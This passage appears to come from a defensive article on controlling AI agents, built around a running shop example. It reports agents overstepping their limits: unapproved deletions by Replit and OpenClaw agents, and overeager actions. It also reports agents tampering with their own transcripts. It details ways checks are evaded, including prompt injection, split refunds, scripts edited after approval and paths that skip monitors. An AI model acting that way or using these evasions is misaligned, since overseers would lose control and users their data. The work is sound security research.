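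OpenAI's reviewer for Codex reviews only actions that need to run outside the sandbox. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions ran inside the sandbox. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for each of the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. After four denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

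Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer approved 99.1% of escalated actions in real internal traffic. It denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overeager behaviour, in which an agent goes further than the user wanted. Its success rate against prompt injection drops from 99.3% to 90.2% when the count includes destructive deletions and data tampering, although OpenAI's researchers often agreed that the missed cases weren't serious enough to block.

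Anthropic reported in March that its classifier for Claude Code wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls and missed 17% of the 52 real overeager actions, or about nine. The classifier has two stages. A quick filter checks each action and blocks anything doubtful, then a slower stage with written reasoning reviews what the filter blocked. The filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls but missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions. The second stage therefore saves users many needless interruptions but lets more overeager actions through.

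Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public. The classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against treating these figures as miss rates on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. The comparison is useful because it covers real work, but users chose their own mode and a language model graded the harm.

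Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both companies' products on 72 prompt injection scenarios, each run ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models with the classifier on, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's reviewer. The difference is mostly due to the agents, not the reviewers. Without any reviewer, the average success rate against the latest Claude models was already 0.09%, so there were almost no successful attacks for the classifier to prevent. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol with full access was 19.03%, so OpenAI's sandbox and reviewer together prevented more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

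Apart from that commissioned test and Apollo's attacks, both companies measured their own products, and both qualify their results. Trębacz and colleagues write that the reviewer shouldn't be treated as a guarantee of security, and they don't offer it as protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could write a harmless-looking request or cause damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't check. Anthropic says its classifier doesn't eliminate risk and recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

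### Ten dangerous actions in ten thousand

A reviewer's usefulness also depends on how rare dangerous actions are. Suppose that 10,000 actions need review and 10 of them are dangerous. If a reviewer blocks a share *d* of dangerous actions and a share *h* of harmless ones, then:

```
dangerous actions stopped = 10 × d
harmless actions stopped  = 9,990 × h
```

For people, d is 13.6%, the rate in the experiment, and h is about 3%, the share of prompts that Claude Code users reject. For Anthropic's classifier, d is 89% and h is 0.4%. For OpenAI's reviewer, d is 90.3% and h is at most 0.9%, the share of escalated actions that it denied.

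| Reviewer | Dangerous actions stopped, of 10 | Harmless actions stopped, of 9,990 | Share of stopped actions that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| People answering every prompt | 1.4 | About 300 | 0.5% |
| Anthropic's classifier | 8.9 | About 40 | 18% |
| OpenAI's reviewer | 9.0 | About 90 | 9% |

The rates come from different tests, so the small gap between the two models isn't meaningful. With the 17% miss rate on real overeager actions, Anthropic's classifier would stop 8.3 of the ten dangerous actions instead of 8.9. The gap between people and the models is much larger. People would answer 10,000 questions and still let through eight or nine of the ten.

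If the classifier reviews everything and a person sees only what it blocks, the person gets about 49 questions instead of 10,000, and nearly one in five concerns a real danger, so the questions are worth reading. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulates sessions in which each prompt makes the next approval more likely. Its ranking of policies changes with the assumed fatigue model, but it similarly concludes that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones matter.

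This arrangement still lets through the one dangerous action that the classifier misses. A hurried person checking what the classifier allows would hardly help. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers blocked only six of them. If the missed action deletes the wrong customer, the shop can't get the data back. For such actions, a rule has to send the call to a person even if a model would allow it.

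### Which actions should reach a person

The shop can divide the work by action class:

| Action | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Reads, writes the shop can restore, and small refunds within the limits | The rules alone |
| Writes that are hard to undo, and cases where the facts are unclear | A model reviewer, and a person if it blocks the call |
| Deletions without a backup, large refunds and messages to many customers | A person other than the requester, working from a draft |
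| Changes to roles, policies and credentials | Nobody, because the agent may not make them |

The rules decide small refunds, even though the shop can't reverse them, because staff issue them all day and the limits on amount and age cap the loss. Prompting staff for each one would train them to click "Approve" out of habit, and they might then do the same for a deletion.

The rarest and worst actions can still go to people, even though people missed 86% of dangerous commands in one experiment. Those testers were answering a stream of routine prompts about somebody else's project. An administrator who sees three deletions a day, with the ticket beside each one, has a much easier job. The evidence that these conditions make people more careful is indirect, mainly that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and that results are better early in a session. The shop could check by occasionally putting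 fake deletions with mismatched tickets into the queue, with execution switched off, and counting how many its administrators catch.

A model reviewer can also review these drafts. If both the model and the person have to approve, each may catch something the other misses, and a few extra refusals do little harm when deletions are rare.

Developers want people involved at much the same points. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% want the agent to check in before it changes critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% want it to pause when instructions are ambiguous. In Claude Code, a user or company can write a rule that requires a person's approval for a particular tool. Anthropic says that no mode approves these calls automatically, including the mode that skips other checks.

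If a person must approve any refund of $500 or more, an agent following planted instructions can issue ten refunds of $450 without approval. *Approve What, Exactly?* simulated splitting payments like this, which succeeded every time when the policy had no limit on the total and never when it had one. The shop should add up the day's refunds for each customer and for each agent, and ask a person once either total passes the threshold.

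## Making sure the approved action is the one that runs

Tomas, the shop's other administrator, reads the draft about customer 311 and clicks "Approve". A program then has to delete the account, and what it does may differ from what Tomas approved.

Suppose an agent writes a script to delete old export files, and the engine reads the script and allows it. If the agent then edits the script before it runs, the engine has not checked the version that runs. A system that accepts the same approval twice can also turn one approved refund into two payments. An agent with its own access to the customer database can act there without any approval.

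Security engineers call the delay between a check and the action that relies on it a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. It can do harm without an attacker, for example if customer 311 withdraws her request just after Tomas clicks. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) is the first study of this gap in language model agents. Lilienthal and Hong wrote 66 realistic tasks to test it, and reduced the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8% by rewriting prompts, monitoring for changes and fusing tools so that checking and acting become one step. Few people are working on the problem. A survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), lists only one other paper on the subject, about web pages that change between a browser agent's plan and its action.

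### Paths that skip the check

Complete mediation, a design principle from the 1970s, requires a system to check every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. The principle also calls for skepticism about saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check. A system that reuses such a result, including an approval, must update it when somebody's authority changes.

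An agent has many ways to act besides calling a tool through the harness. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, list 15 paths by which a model's decision can take effect, and work out which of them a check can cover from each place where companies install one. Four of the eight arrangements they compare are enough to show the pattern:

| Where the check sits | Paths it always checks, of 15 | What it can inspect |
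|---|---|---|
| A gateway in front of remote tool servers | 1 | The full request, with its arguments |
| A gateway that also carries calls to local tool servers, with other network traffic blocked | 3 | The full request, with its arguments |
| The harness's own permission system | 5 | Tool name, arguments and session |
| The kernel, the core of the operating system | 13 | Files, network addresses and processes, but not the tool or the session |

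A few more paths are covered only in some set-ups, such as work that the agent hands to a second agent. Five paths escape every arrangement except the kernel's:

- operations that a tool's own code performs directly on files or the network
- requests passed through a helper program on the same machine
- jobs handed to a scheduler
- processes that keep running after the call that started them has ended
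- requests that a tool server sends back into the harness

Even the kernel covers scheduled jobs only in some set-ups. Adding a gateway to a harness check doesn't help with any of the five, because they pass through neither the gateway nor the check.

These counts come from analysis of the designs, and at least one entry looks too pessimistic. Toyoda and colleagues cite Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files as an example of direct operations that harness checks miss. But Claude Code's permission system does check some file edits, since its classifier has rules about changes outside the project folder.

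Toyoda and colleagues also replayed 15 fixed actions, with no language model involved, while a separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened. They compared this record with each control's log to see which actions the control had checked. One arrangement combined a harness's permission system with a gateway from Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, the one that Strands Agents connects to. This pair checked all seven tool calls. The other eight actions, which wrote files, started programs, opened network connections and read credentials, took effect without a check.

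By contrast, ActPlane, a control that works in the kernel, checked seven of those eight actions but missed all seven tool calls. In theory a kernel control can detect tool calls too, but it only checks the operations its developers have connected it to. The two arrangements together would have covered 14 of the 15 actions, though nobody ran them together.

The 15 actions cover only four of the 15 paths, so the analysis of the other 11 is untested. "Checked" here means only that the action reached a control, not that the control made the right decision.

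A kernel control could record that a program connected to the payment service, but it couldn't apply the shop's refund rule, because it doesn't have access to the amount and order number in the request ($38 on order 4417). A gateway has those details, but only if the agent sends the request through it.

The shop can make most of the 15 paths useless for sending money instead of watching them all. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) describes a design in which the model never receives credentials for the database or the refund service. The model can only propose actions, and a separate program called the executor holds the credentials. Even if a process that the agent leaves running in the background escapes every check, it can't refund anybody. This gives the shop complete mediation for refunds and deletions, the actions it cares most about.

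The same approach works less well for coding agents, because running commands on the machine is their job.

### Four roles between the agent and the machine

Jing built and tested a design for agents that run commands. It divides the work among four roles:

1. The planner drafts an action.
2. The policy gate applies a file of 17 rules and answers allow, ask or deny. If the answer is "ask" and nobody responds within a fixed time, the request counts as denied.
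3. The executor holds the privileges. It checks the approval again and then runs the action.
4. The auditor reads the log on a schedule and reports anything unresolved, but it doesn't decide whether an action runs.

Jing assumes that the agent is the attacker, either because someone has taken it over with an injected instruction or because it is pursuing its goal too hard. The agent can propose any action, change a file after approval and try to reuse or forge an approval. It can't alter the gate, the rules or the log, because it has no write access to them.

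The planner can submit a shell command as plain text or fill in a structured request, which might look like this:

```
{
  "operation": "delete_file",
  "path":      "/shop/exports/2026-03.csv"
}
```

The operation has to come from a fixed list, the path has to be complete, and each argument has a declared type. The gate can therefore compare the path with its rules without interpreting shell text.

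A version of the system that accepted only structured requests let through four of 18 attacks (22.2%). This rate isn't comparable with the other versions' rates, because most attacks in Jing's benchmark exist only as shell text. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 9% to 45%.

### What an approval has to contain

If Tomas's click only produced the word "approved", the executor couldn't tell which action he meant. The system therefore issues an approval credential, a record tied to one particular action. For the deletion, it might contain:

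```
{
  "session":  "s-5521",
  "action":   "delete_customer",
  "digest":   "9f2c41...",
  "ticket":   {"id": "931", "version": 4},
  "policy":   "erasure rule, version 12",
  "approver": "tomas",
  "expires":  "14:07",
  "uses":     1
}
```

The digest is a short fingerprint that a program computes from the exact bytes of a file or a request. Changing a single character gives a different digest. The executor computes it again and compares:

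```
run(a) only if   H(a) = digest   and   the credential is unused
                 and   now < expires   and   the ticket is still at version 4
```

Here, a is the action about to run and H is the function that computes the digest. The agent must not be able to create or change credentials, so the approval system has to sign them or store them where the agent has no write access.

For a script, the executor should copy the file to a place where the agent can't write, then check and run that copy. If it checked the original and then reopened it to run it, the agent would have another, very brief chance to change it.

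Jing's first version checked only that the stated intention hadn't changed. In an end-to-end test, seven scripts were altered after approval, and two of them ran and deleted a decoy file. Once the approval credential covered the script's bytes, none of the seven ran.

*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a simpler way to keep the request from changing. When a call needs approval, the system saves a complete snapshot of the call and resumes from it after approval. However, circumstances can change after the snapshot is saved. If Tomas approves a deletion on Monday that was drafted and saved on Friday, the snapshot still names customer 311, but she may have withdrawn her ticket on Saturday.

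The ticket's version number in the credential deals with this. *Insuring Every Action* uses a more general form, in which the credential includes a digest of all the data the decision relied on. If any of that data has changed, the executor can't use the credential, and the system has to evaluate the request again, fall back to a safe default or ask somebody. The digest should cover only facts that matter to the decision. If it covered the customer's last login, a harmless visit to the website would cancel Tomas's approval.

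### Using an approval only once

The credential allows one use, and the executor has to record that use before the action is confirmed. If it waits for the payment service to confirm a refund, and the connection drops after the money has gone out, the credential still looks unused and the agent can send the refund again.

*Agenra* (2026) presents a language for writing agent permissions, in which the system marks an approval as used just before it calls the tool. The paper proves that each approval can then lead to at most one call from that system, even if the tool fails. A refund that fails for an ordinary reason therefore needs a fresh approval, which is annoying but much better than issuing the refund twice.

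In Jing's system, the executor records when an approval has been used. An earlier version accepted approvals that had already been used, and blocked only 77.8% of the attempts in the relevant test. Making approvals single-use raised this to 100%. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports a mechanism that rejected all 452 attempts to reuse a token immediately, but that test ran in one process, where preventing reuse is easier. If the shop runs several executors, two of them could look up the same credential at the same moment and both find it unused. They need a shared database that checks the credential and marks it as used in one indivisible step.

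Single-use tokens also don't prevent every repeated action. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) points out that an agent can request the same action again and receive a new token. For example, the payment service sends the $38 refund for order 4417, but its confirmation never arrives. The agent concludes that the refund failed and requests it again. The new token is valid and unused, so the executor accepts it, and the customer receives $76 in total.

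The solution is to record what has happened under an identifier for the action as well as under the token's number. For the refund, the identifier could combine the order, the amount and the ticket. The executor would then find that it had already tried this refund and check its status with the payment service before sending more money. The shop's refund rule, which compares the amount with what the customer has already been refunded, also gives some protection, but only if the first refund has reached the database. If its confirmation was lost, it may not have.

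Each tool needs its own definition of "the same action". Refunds of 38 and 38.00 should count as the same action, while refunds on two different orders should not. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* requires the system to reject a call if it can't tell whether two calls are the same action. A customer with two broken mugs in one order might then have to wait for a person to approve the second refund.

### How much each layer stopped

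Jing tested the four-role design on 313 cases. Of these, 54 are ordinary tasks, 74 are plainly dangerous operations and 122 are disguised ones. Another 31 involve altered actions or misused approvals, and 32 involve deliberate faults such as a missing policy file. Five of the disguised attacks could not have run on the test machine, so the success rates below use the other 117.

| Configuration | Disguised attacks that got through, of 117 | Ordinary tasks denied, of 54 |
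|---|---|---|
| No gate | 115 (98.3%) | 0 |
| Gate that matches the text of commands | 51 (43.6%) | 0 |
| Full rule layer | 36 (30.8%) | 0 |
| Full rule layer with byte checks | 36 (30.8%) | 0 |
| The same with a sandbox | 9 (7.7%) | 6 (11.1%) |

Each improvement blocked attacks that had succeeded before and let no new ones through. The full layer is far better than an instruction in a prompt, which let 94.7% of the disguised operations through in Jing's smaller test of language models. But 36 attacks, nearly a third, still got past the rules. The sandbox stopped 27 of them because it limits what a process can access, however the command is written.

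The byte checks made no difference to these attacks, since nobody altered the actions after approval. In the 31 cases built around altered actions and misused approvals, the checks raised the number blocked from 19 (61.3%) to 28 (90.3%).

The complete system wrongly allowed 23.0% of the plainly dangerous cases (17 of 74), but a smaller share of the disguised attacks. Jing counted "ask" as permission, as in the prompt test, which may partly explain this strange result.

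All six denials of ordinary tasks came from a mismatch between the rules and the sandbox, not from the rules themselves. The gate let the agent write to its workspace and a temporary folder, but the sandbox allowed writing only in the session's own folder, so an approved write could still fail. Making the gate and the sandbox allow the same folders would presumably remove some of these denials.

### The sandbox in the model and the real one

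The 7.7% is partly a prediction. For the full benchmark, Jing used a program that modelled the sandbox's behaviour instead of running every attack in the sandbox. The program also counted some harmless reads as writes, so the share of denied tasks was 20.4% before Jing reviewed the cases and corrected it to 11.1%.

Jing then ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, five (7.6%) had an effect. The two percentages agree mostly by luck. The model had also predicted that five of the 94 attacks would succeed, but none of them was among the five that succeeded in the sandbox.

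Three of the five real successes deleted files inside the workspace, where the sandbox lets the agent write. In another, the agent had created some of the affected files itself, which made the result harder to interpret. The fifth was a true escape that deleted a decoy file outside the workspace, and the sandbox reported no error. Jing's model included the assumption that a sandbox that blocks writing to a location also blocks deletion there, but the real sandbox protected less of the machine against deletion than against writing.

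A team that relies on a sandbox should therefore test deletion separately. It could place disposable files in each location that matters, have the agent's process try to delete them, and then inspect each location directly to see whether the files are still there. The absence of an error message is not enough, because it was not reliable evidence in Jing's test.

Comparing results with the sandbox on and off gives better evidence that it works. Of 88 attacks, 45 were refused with the sandbox on but ran with it off, and no attack ran only with it on. These tests can be risky. In the first attempt without the sandbox, two attacks reached Jing's live system and deleted a protected file, which Jing restored before rerunning the test with stricter exclusions.

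Jing designed the system, wrote the attacks and ran them alone, on a single Windows machine. Jing fixed the benchmark before testing any version, which prevents the worst kind of tuning, but an outside attacker would probably try things Jing hadn't thought of. The benchmark also starts from an action someone has already written, so it can't show how often a real agent would propose such an action.

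Jing found all four defects by running the benchmark rather than by reviewing the design. One was a programming error that caused two kinds of structured request to fail every time. The system reported each failure as a denial, which made it look safer than it was. A test that counted only blocked attacks would have given the system a higher score because of the error.

### What the audit record must hold

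After a deletion, someone may need to establish who asked for it, who approved it and what happened. Jing's log records the gate's decision, the execution, its result and the closing of the case. For customer 311, a complete record might have these entries:

| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Request | The exact call, Priya as the user, the order-support agent, the session and ticket 931 |
| Verdict | "Ask", with the rule that matched and its version |
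| Approval | Tomas, the time and the digest of the call he approved |
| Start | The credential marked as used, before the executor contacts the database |
| Result | What the database deleted, or the error it returned |

The system should write each log entry when the event happens. If it writes the log only at the end, a crash halfway through a deletion leaves no record of the steps that ran. The entries should identify the customer by number only, since a log with her name and address would keep the data she asked the shop to erase.

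The agent must not be able to edit the log. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, showed that this is a practical concern. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) reports that an investigation by the evaluation organization METR found agents researching how to tamper with their own transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts reviewed, agents had altered what their tool calls returned.

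The company that runs the agent might also want to change an embarrassing record. Hua and colleagues make such changes detectable by linking the entries in a chain:

```
h(0) = H(session)
h(n) = H( h(n−1) ‖ H(record n) )
```

The symbol ‖ means the program joins the two values before computing the digest. Since each digest depends on the one before it, changing record 3 changes h(3) and every later value. The software signs each new value and sends it to the user, so the company can't rewrite an old entry without contradicting the user's copy.

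A company could still run a call and never record it. To prevent this, the software also signs a description of each call beforehand, and the call runs only after the user's program has stored the signed description. Recording and signing add less than 80 milliseconds per call. The scheme assumes that the harness records calls correctly, and if somebody has modified the harness, the chain will preserve a false record.

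### Entries that disappear

Logs can also lose entries by accident. When Jing had several processes write to the log at once, some entries vanished without an error:

| Processes writing at once | Entries lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

Each process wrote to the same log file without waiting for the others, so their writes could collide. Twelve lines also contained only part of an entry. The program that read the log silently skipped these broken lines, so counting them required a separate check.

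The log was complete in the main benchmark because the benchmark ran one case at a time. A company that tested its agent the same way would find nothing wrong until it ran several agents together.

Jing fixed the problem by making each process lock the file, write its entry in one operation and wait until the entry is on disk. After that, no entries disappeared in tests with up to eight processes, each repeated five times. Each write took about 4.5 times as long, which hardly matters for an agent that takes seconds on each step.

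Missing log entries weaken the approvals as well as later investigations. Jing's executor checks the log to determine whether a credential has been used. If the entry marking it as used is missing, the executor could accept the credential again. The shop should therefore have the executor refuse to act when it can't write to the log.

### Two deletions that nobody approved

In July 2025, a coding agent from the programming tools company Replit deleted a customer's production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the live system.

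In February 2026, the open-source agent OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to an alignment director at Meta Superintelligence Labs. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to wait for her approval. By her account, the agent omitted her instruction to wait when it summarized its long conversation history to save space.

Hua and colleagues examine both cases in their proposal for agent insurance. A company that provides an agent makes a checkable promise, such as "no destructive action without permission", and deposits money. If the record shows that the agent broke the promise, the user gets a payment. To check this example promise, a verifier looks for a permission that came before the action and matches its session, action number, tool and inputs. Permission to send one email doesn't cover a different recipient or a changed message.

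In the Replit case, the verifier would have found a deletion with no earlier permission if the company had declared the database tool destructive and recorded its calls. The customer then wouldn't have had to rely on the chief executive's goodwill for a refund. But the database would still have been deleted. To prevent that, an executor would have had to check for permission before running the command. A policy engine could also have read the code freeze from the company's own systems and denied every change to the live database.

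The mailbox case shows why the permission has to be stored outside the conversation. The director's instruction was part of the text that the agent summarized, so it could disappear. If the harness had required a credential for each deletion, the executor would have refused the deletions even if a poor summary had made the agent forget to ask.

Structured records helped a verifier detect many more policy violations in a test by Hua and colleagues. They ran two models on a benchmark of customer service tasks for an airline and a retailer, and 274 of the runs contained a violation of the company's policy. With ordinary logs, in which a customer's consent is just a sentence in the chat, the verifier detected 49 of these (18%). When consent and other facts were recorded as separate structured entries, it detected 164 (60%). Across all three benchmarks in the study, the share of runs with violations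 in which the verifier found at least one rose from 63.6% to 79.8%. False alarms increased slightly, from 6.7% to 7.4% of the runs without a violation. Three language models labelled the customer service runs, and they agreed with human reviewers on 27 of the 30 that people checked. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but labelling errors probably don't explain the large gain.

When a command goes through a shell, it can match the approved text exactly and still do something the approver didn't expect. If OpenClaw deleted the emails with a shell command, a verifier could establish that nobody had approved the command, but not which emails it had removed. In another case from July 2026, an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol deleted a user's home directory because its command referred to the wrong location once the system filled in a variable. A person could have approved that exact command,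 the executor could have confirmed that it was unchanged, and the files would still have been lost. A tool that accepts only a list of named files or numbered messages avoids this, because the approver can see what the call will delete.

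## Privilege escalation: which routes the rules close

The executor can confirm that Tomas approved a deletion, but not that the agent obtained its authority properly. An agent can use a more senior person's authority, get another agent to act for it, rewrite the rules, use a password it finds in a file, or combine several permitted actions into a result that no rule permits. Each route needs a different defence.

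Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation more broadly, as any action an agent takes outside the smallest set that the user's request requires. If Maria asks for a refund and the agent also reads a stranger's order, that is escalation, even though her role lets her read the order. The definition is useful for judging a session afterwards, but an engine can't apply it directly, because nobody knows the smallest set in advance. An engine can only compare a call with recorded permissions.

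### Borrowing the agent's authority

The classic case comes from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler there, a program that translates source code, stored in a system directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler had permission to write to SYSX because it kept usage statistics there, but the directory also held the company's billing records. According to a summary from the Swiss university EPFL, a user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write to that file, and it could, so the output overwrote the bills.

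According to the University of Texas at Austin lecture slides *The Confused Deputy*, the compiler had two sources of authority. The user's authority covered the user's own files, and the system's authority covered SYSX. The request to open a file did not record which authority the compiler was using.

The shop has the same privilege escalation problem if Maria can use an agent with a powerful service account to delete a customer record that she isn't allowed to delete herself. Allowing an action only when the user, the agent and the task all have permission for it closes this route, provided that the policy engine takes the user's identity from the login.

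A plain intersection can be too strict. It would also have blocked the legitimate work of Hardy's compiler, which had to write to a statistics file that its users couldn't access. At the shop, every refund needs an entry in the audit log, but Maria must not be able to write there. The executor should write the entry under its own authority, at a fixed location that neither Maria nor the model can choose.

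Hardy's own answer was capabilities, which are references that name an object and carry permission to use it. If users had to give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, nobody could have given it one for the billing file, because no user had one.

### Getting another agent to act

Ji and colleagues built a case in which one agent controls a house's smart lock and the owner installs a web browser with its own search agent. They used AIOS-AutoGen, a framework in which agents broadcast messages to each other. The search agent's outside developer had given it hidden instructions to ask for the front door to be unlocked before every search. The search agent had no tool for the lock, but when the owner searched for something, it broadcast the unlock request and the lock agent opened the door.

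The attack also works when the search agent isn't malicious. Ji and colleagues planted the instruction in content that the agent retrieved, and the agent passed the instruction on.

A check on the lock agent alone finds little wrong, since the owner may unlock the door and so may the lock agent. The problem is where the request came from. SEAgent, their defence, records this in a graph. Users, agents, tools and databases are the nodes, and an arrow shows that information passed from one to another. Before a tool runs, the decision engine searches the graph for forbidden paths. With the variables renamed, the rule for this attack is:

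```
Goal deny
Path agent:$Source -> * -> tool:$Target
Rule Source.integrity == "UNFILTERED" AND Target.sensitivity != "LOW"
```

An "unfiltered" agent is one that nobody has verified, and the star stands for whatever lies between it and the tool. Here the path runs from the browser agent through the lock agent to `UnlockDoor`, a high-sensitivity tool, so the engine blocks the call. These rules are mandatory, so no agent can waive them, however many other agents it goes through.

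Similar rules cover untrusted text from tools and from databases that the agent searches. Ji and colleagues compared SEAgent with IsolateGPT, an earlier defence in which one model plans the work and isolated models use the tools. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, with ranges where the benchmark has several kinds of harm:

| Test | No defence | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
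| AgentDojo, text planted in tool results | 39.14% | 0.82% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, planted text that causes harm | 7.19% to 21.76% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, planted text that steals data | 43.32% to 46.08% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, a poisoned database read by the planning model | 49.67% to 80.00% | 42.98% to 54.55% | 0% |

All of these tests use a single agent. The evidence for the smart lock rule is one worked example, because Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for attacks between agents. They also ran SEAgent on a multi-agent benchmark, but without labels or rules, so that test measures only the overhead and the effect of its memory design.

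The rules behind SEAgent's zeros may also block legitimate actions. One rule blocks any write or outward action of moderate or high sensitivity once unfiltered outside content has influenced the agent. A customer's ticket is unfiltered outside content and a refund is a high-sensitivity action, so this rule would block Maria's proper $38 refund on order 4417.

Ji and colleagues measured ordinary work on a different benchmark, API-Bank. SEAgent got 68% to 75% of tool calls right, depending on the number of tools in a task, while an unprotected agent got 63% to 79%. SEAgent wrongly blocked only two tasks, both after the agent had read Wikipedia. But the shop is more like AgentDojo, where the work often arrives in other people's messages. On that benchmark, the similar rule that Palumbo and colleagues tried cut the number of completed tasks by more than half.

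The shop could add an exception for the path from `read_ticket` to `issue_refund`. SEAgent tries its most specific rules first, so the exception would take precedence. But the exception would allow the ten refunds requested in white text, unless the shop also limited the amounts and order numbers. SEAgent also allows any call that no rule matches, so a call to a tool with a missing or wrong label can go through unchecked.

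Asking another agent for an approval is a variation on this route. Maria's agent might tell Priya's agent that Priya has already agreed to delete customer 311. Applying separation of duty to the people behind the agents stops Maria from using a second agent of her own to approve the request, but it doesn't stop her agent from misleading Priya's. To prevent that, approvals should come only from an interface where no agent's credentials work, so that a message between agents can't count as an approval.

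### Splitting the agent in two

SEAgent lets the agent read hostile text and then restricts what it does. Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, keep the text away from the agent that has the authority. Their design, PFI, has a trusted agent with a privileged access token and an untrusted agent whose token opens little or nothing. At the shop, a refund would go like this:

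1. Maria asks the trusted agent to refund the order in ticket 902. It calls `read_ticket`, and the software stores the text and returns only a label, such as #DATA0.
2. The trusted agent asks the untrusted agent for the order number and amount in #DATA0. The untrusted agent reads the whole ticket, including any white text, but it has no access to the payment service.
3. The software stores the two answers and gives the trusted agent the labels #DATA1 and #DATA2.
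4. The trusted agent calls `issue_refund` with those labels. Before replacing them with the real values, the software asks Maria, because untrusted data is about to control a privileged action.

White text could still change the order number in step 2, but it can't make the trusted agent start ten more refunds, because that agent never receives the text. The question to Maria shows the actual values and where they came from, so she can compare the order number with the ticket.

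This works less well if Maria only says "deal with this ticket", since the trusted agent then needs the ticket's text to decide what to do. PFI lets the agent read the text if it requests it as an instruction and Maria confirms that she trusts it. The trusted agent, which holds the privileges, then receives the whole ticket, including the white text. The confirmation question would include the hidden line, but Maria would have to read far enough to see it.

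Kim and colleagues added false information and phishing links to AgentDojo's usual planted instructions. With GPT-4o as the model, the 97 tasks gave these results:

| Design | Tasks in which an attack succeeded | Tasks completed with no successful attack | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.44% | 12.37% | 0 |
| IsolateGPT | 72.16% | About 10% | 0.04 |
| PFI | 0% | 61.86% | 1.49 |
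| A question before every tool call | 0% | Not reported | 4.11 |

Kim and colleagues counted an attack as failed whenever the software raised an alert, since the user might then refuse, so PFI's 0% attack success rate depends on the user. By that measure, asking before every call also scores 0%. PFI's advantage is that it prompts the user 64% less often, and does so where untrusted data reaches a privileged action. Kim and colleagues didn't test whether people respond well to those prompts, and Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands they were shown.

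IsolateGPT does far worse here than in Ji and colleagues' test. Kim and colleagues built their own version, which treats related tools as one application and doesn't isolate them from each other. They also counted the tasks affected rather than the attempts that succeeded. The two groups got 0.82% and 72.16% for the same defence on versions of the same benchmark, so success rates from different papers are weak evidence of which defence is better.

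The split also means that the agent completes fewer ordinary tasks. Ignoring the attacks, the unprotected agent completed 81.44% of the tasks, about 20 percentage points more than PFI. Kim and colleagues examined 108 tasks that only the unprotected agent had completed. In 76% of them, PFI's model had misused a label or sent the untrusted agent a poor query. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes. PFI also took 63% longer on AgentDojo and used 91% more tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for.

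In another test, on 19 file and shell tasks, attacks succeeded in every task without a defence and in none with PFI, which completed 13 of the 19. The untrusted agent's shell ran in a sandbox that couldn't open private files. The split between trusted and untrusted agents depends on such limits. If the untrusted agent could read a file containing a powerful password, its weak token would no longer restrict its access.

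### Rewriting the rules

An agent that can change the rules could grant itself the administrator role, edit the policy file or create a new key. The shop's policy forbids this agent from using the tools for any of these actions, and prohibitions override permissions, so the ban applies whatever Priya's role permits.

That prohibition fails if the agent can make such changes without using the tools. A coding agent could do so by editing the policy file, so the agent must not have write access to the policy, the list of tool classes or the database of roles.

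Some permissions have to change during a task because the agent learns what the task requires as it works. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the agent only needs to find that email. But the list calls for a summary of recent emails to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the agent needs more tools. One of those recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker, so the proper request for more permissions and the attacker's request both arrive by email.

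Progent has a language model write the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything else. After a tool result, the model may propose a new policy. An SMT solver, a program of the same kind as Z3 in ActGov, then compares the two. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current policy P allows, and P′ is the proposal, then:

```
narrowing:   A(P′) ⊆ A(P)
expansion:   A(P′) ⊈ A(P)
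```

The solver looks for a call that P′ allows and P doesn't. If there is none, the proposal is a narrowing and takes effect at once. If there is one, the proposal is an expansion and needs approval. Suppose the current policy allows a refund of up to $38 on order 4417:

| Proposed policy | Result |
|---|---|
| Up to $20 on order 4417 | Narrowing |
| Up to $38 on any order | Expansion |
| Up to $20 on any order | Expansion, because it would allow $20 on order 4390 |

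The last proposal looks stricter because it lowers the limit, so a person skimming it might accept it. Comparing the complete sets of calls reveals the mistake.

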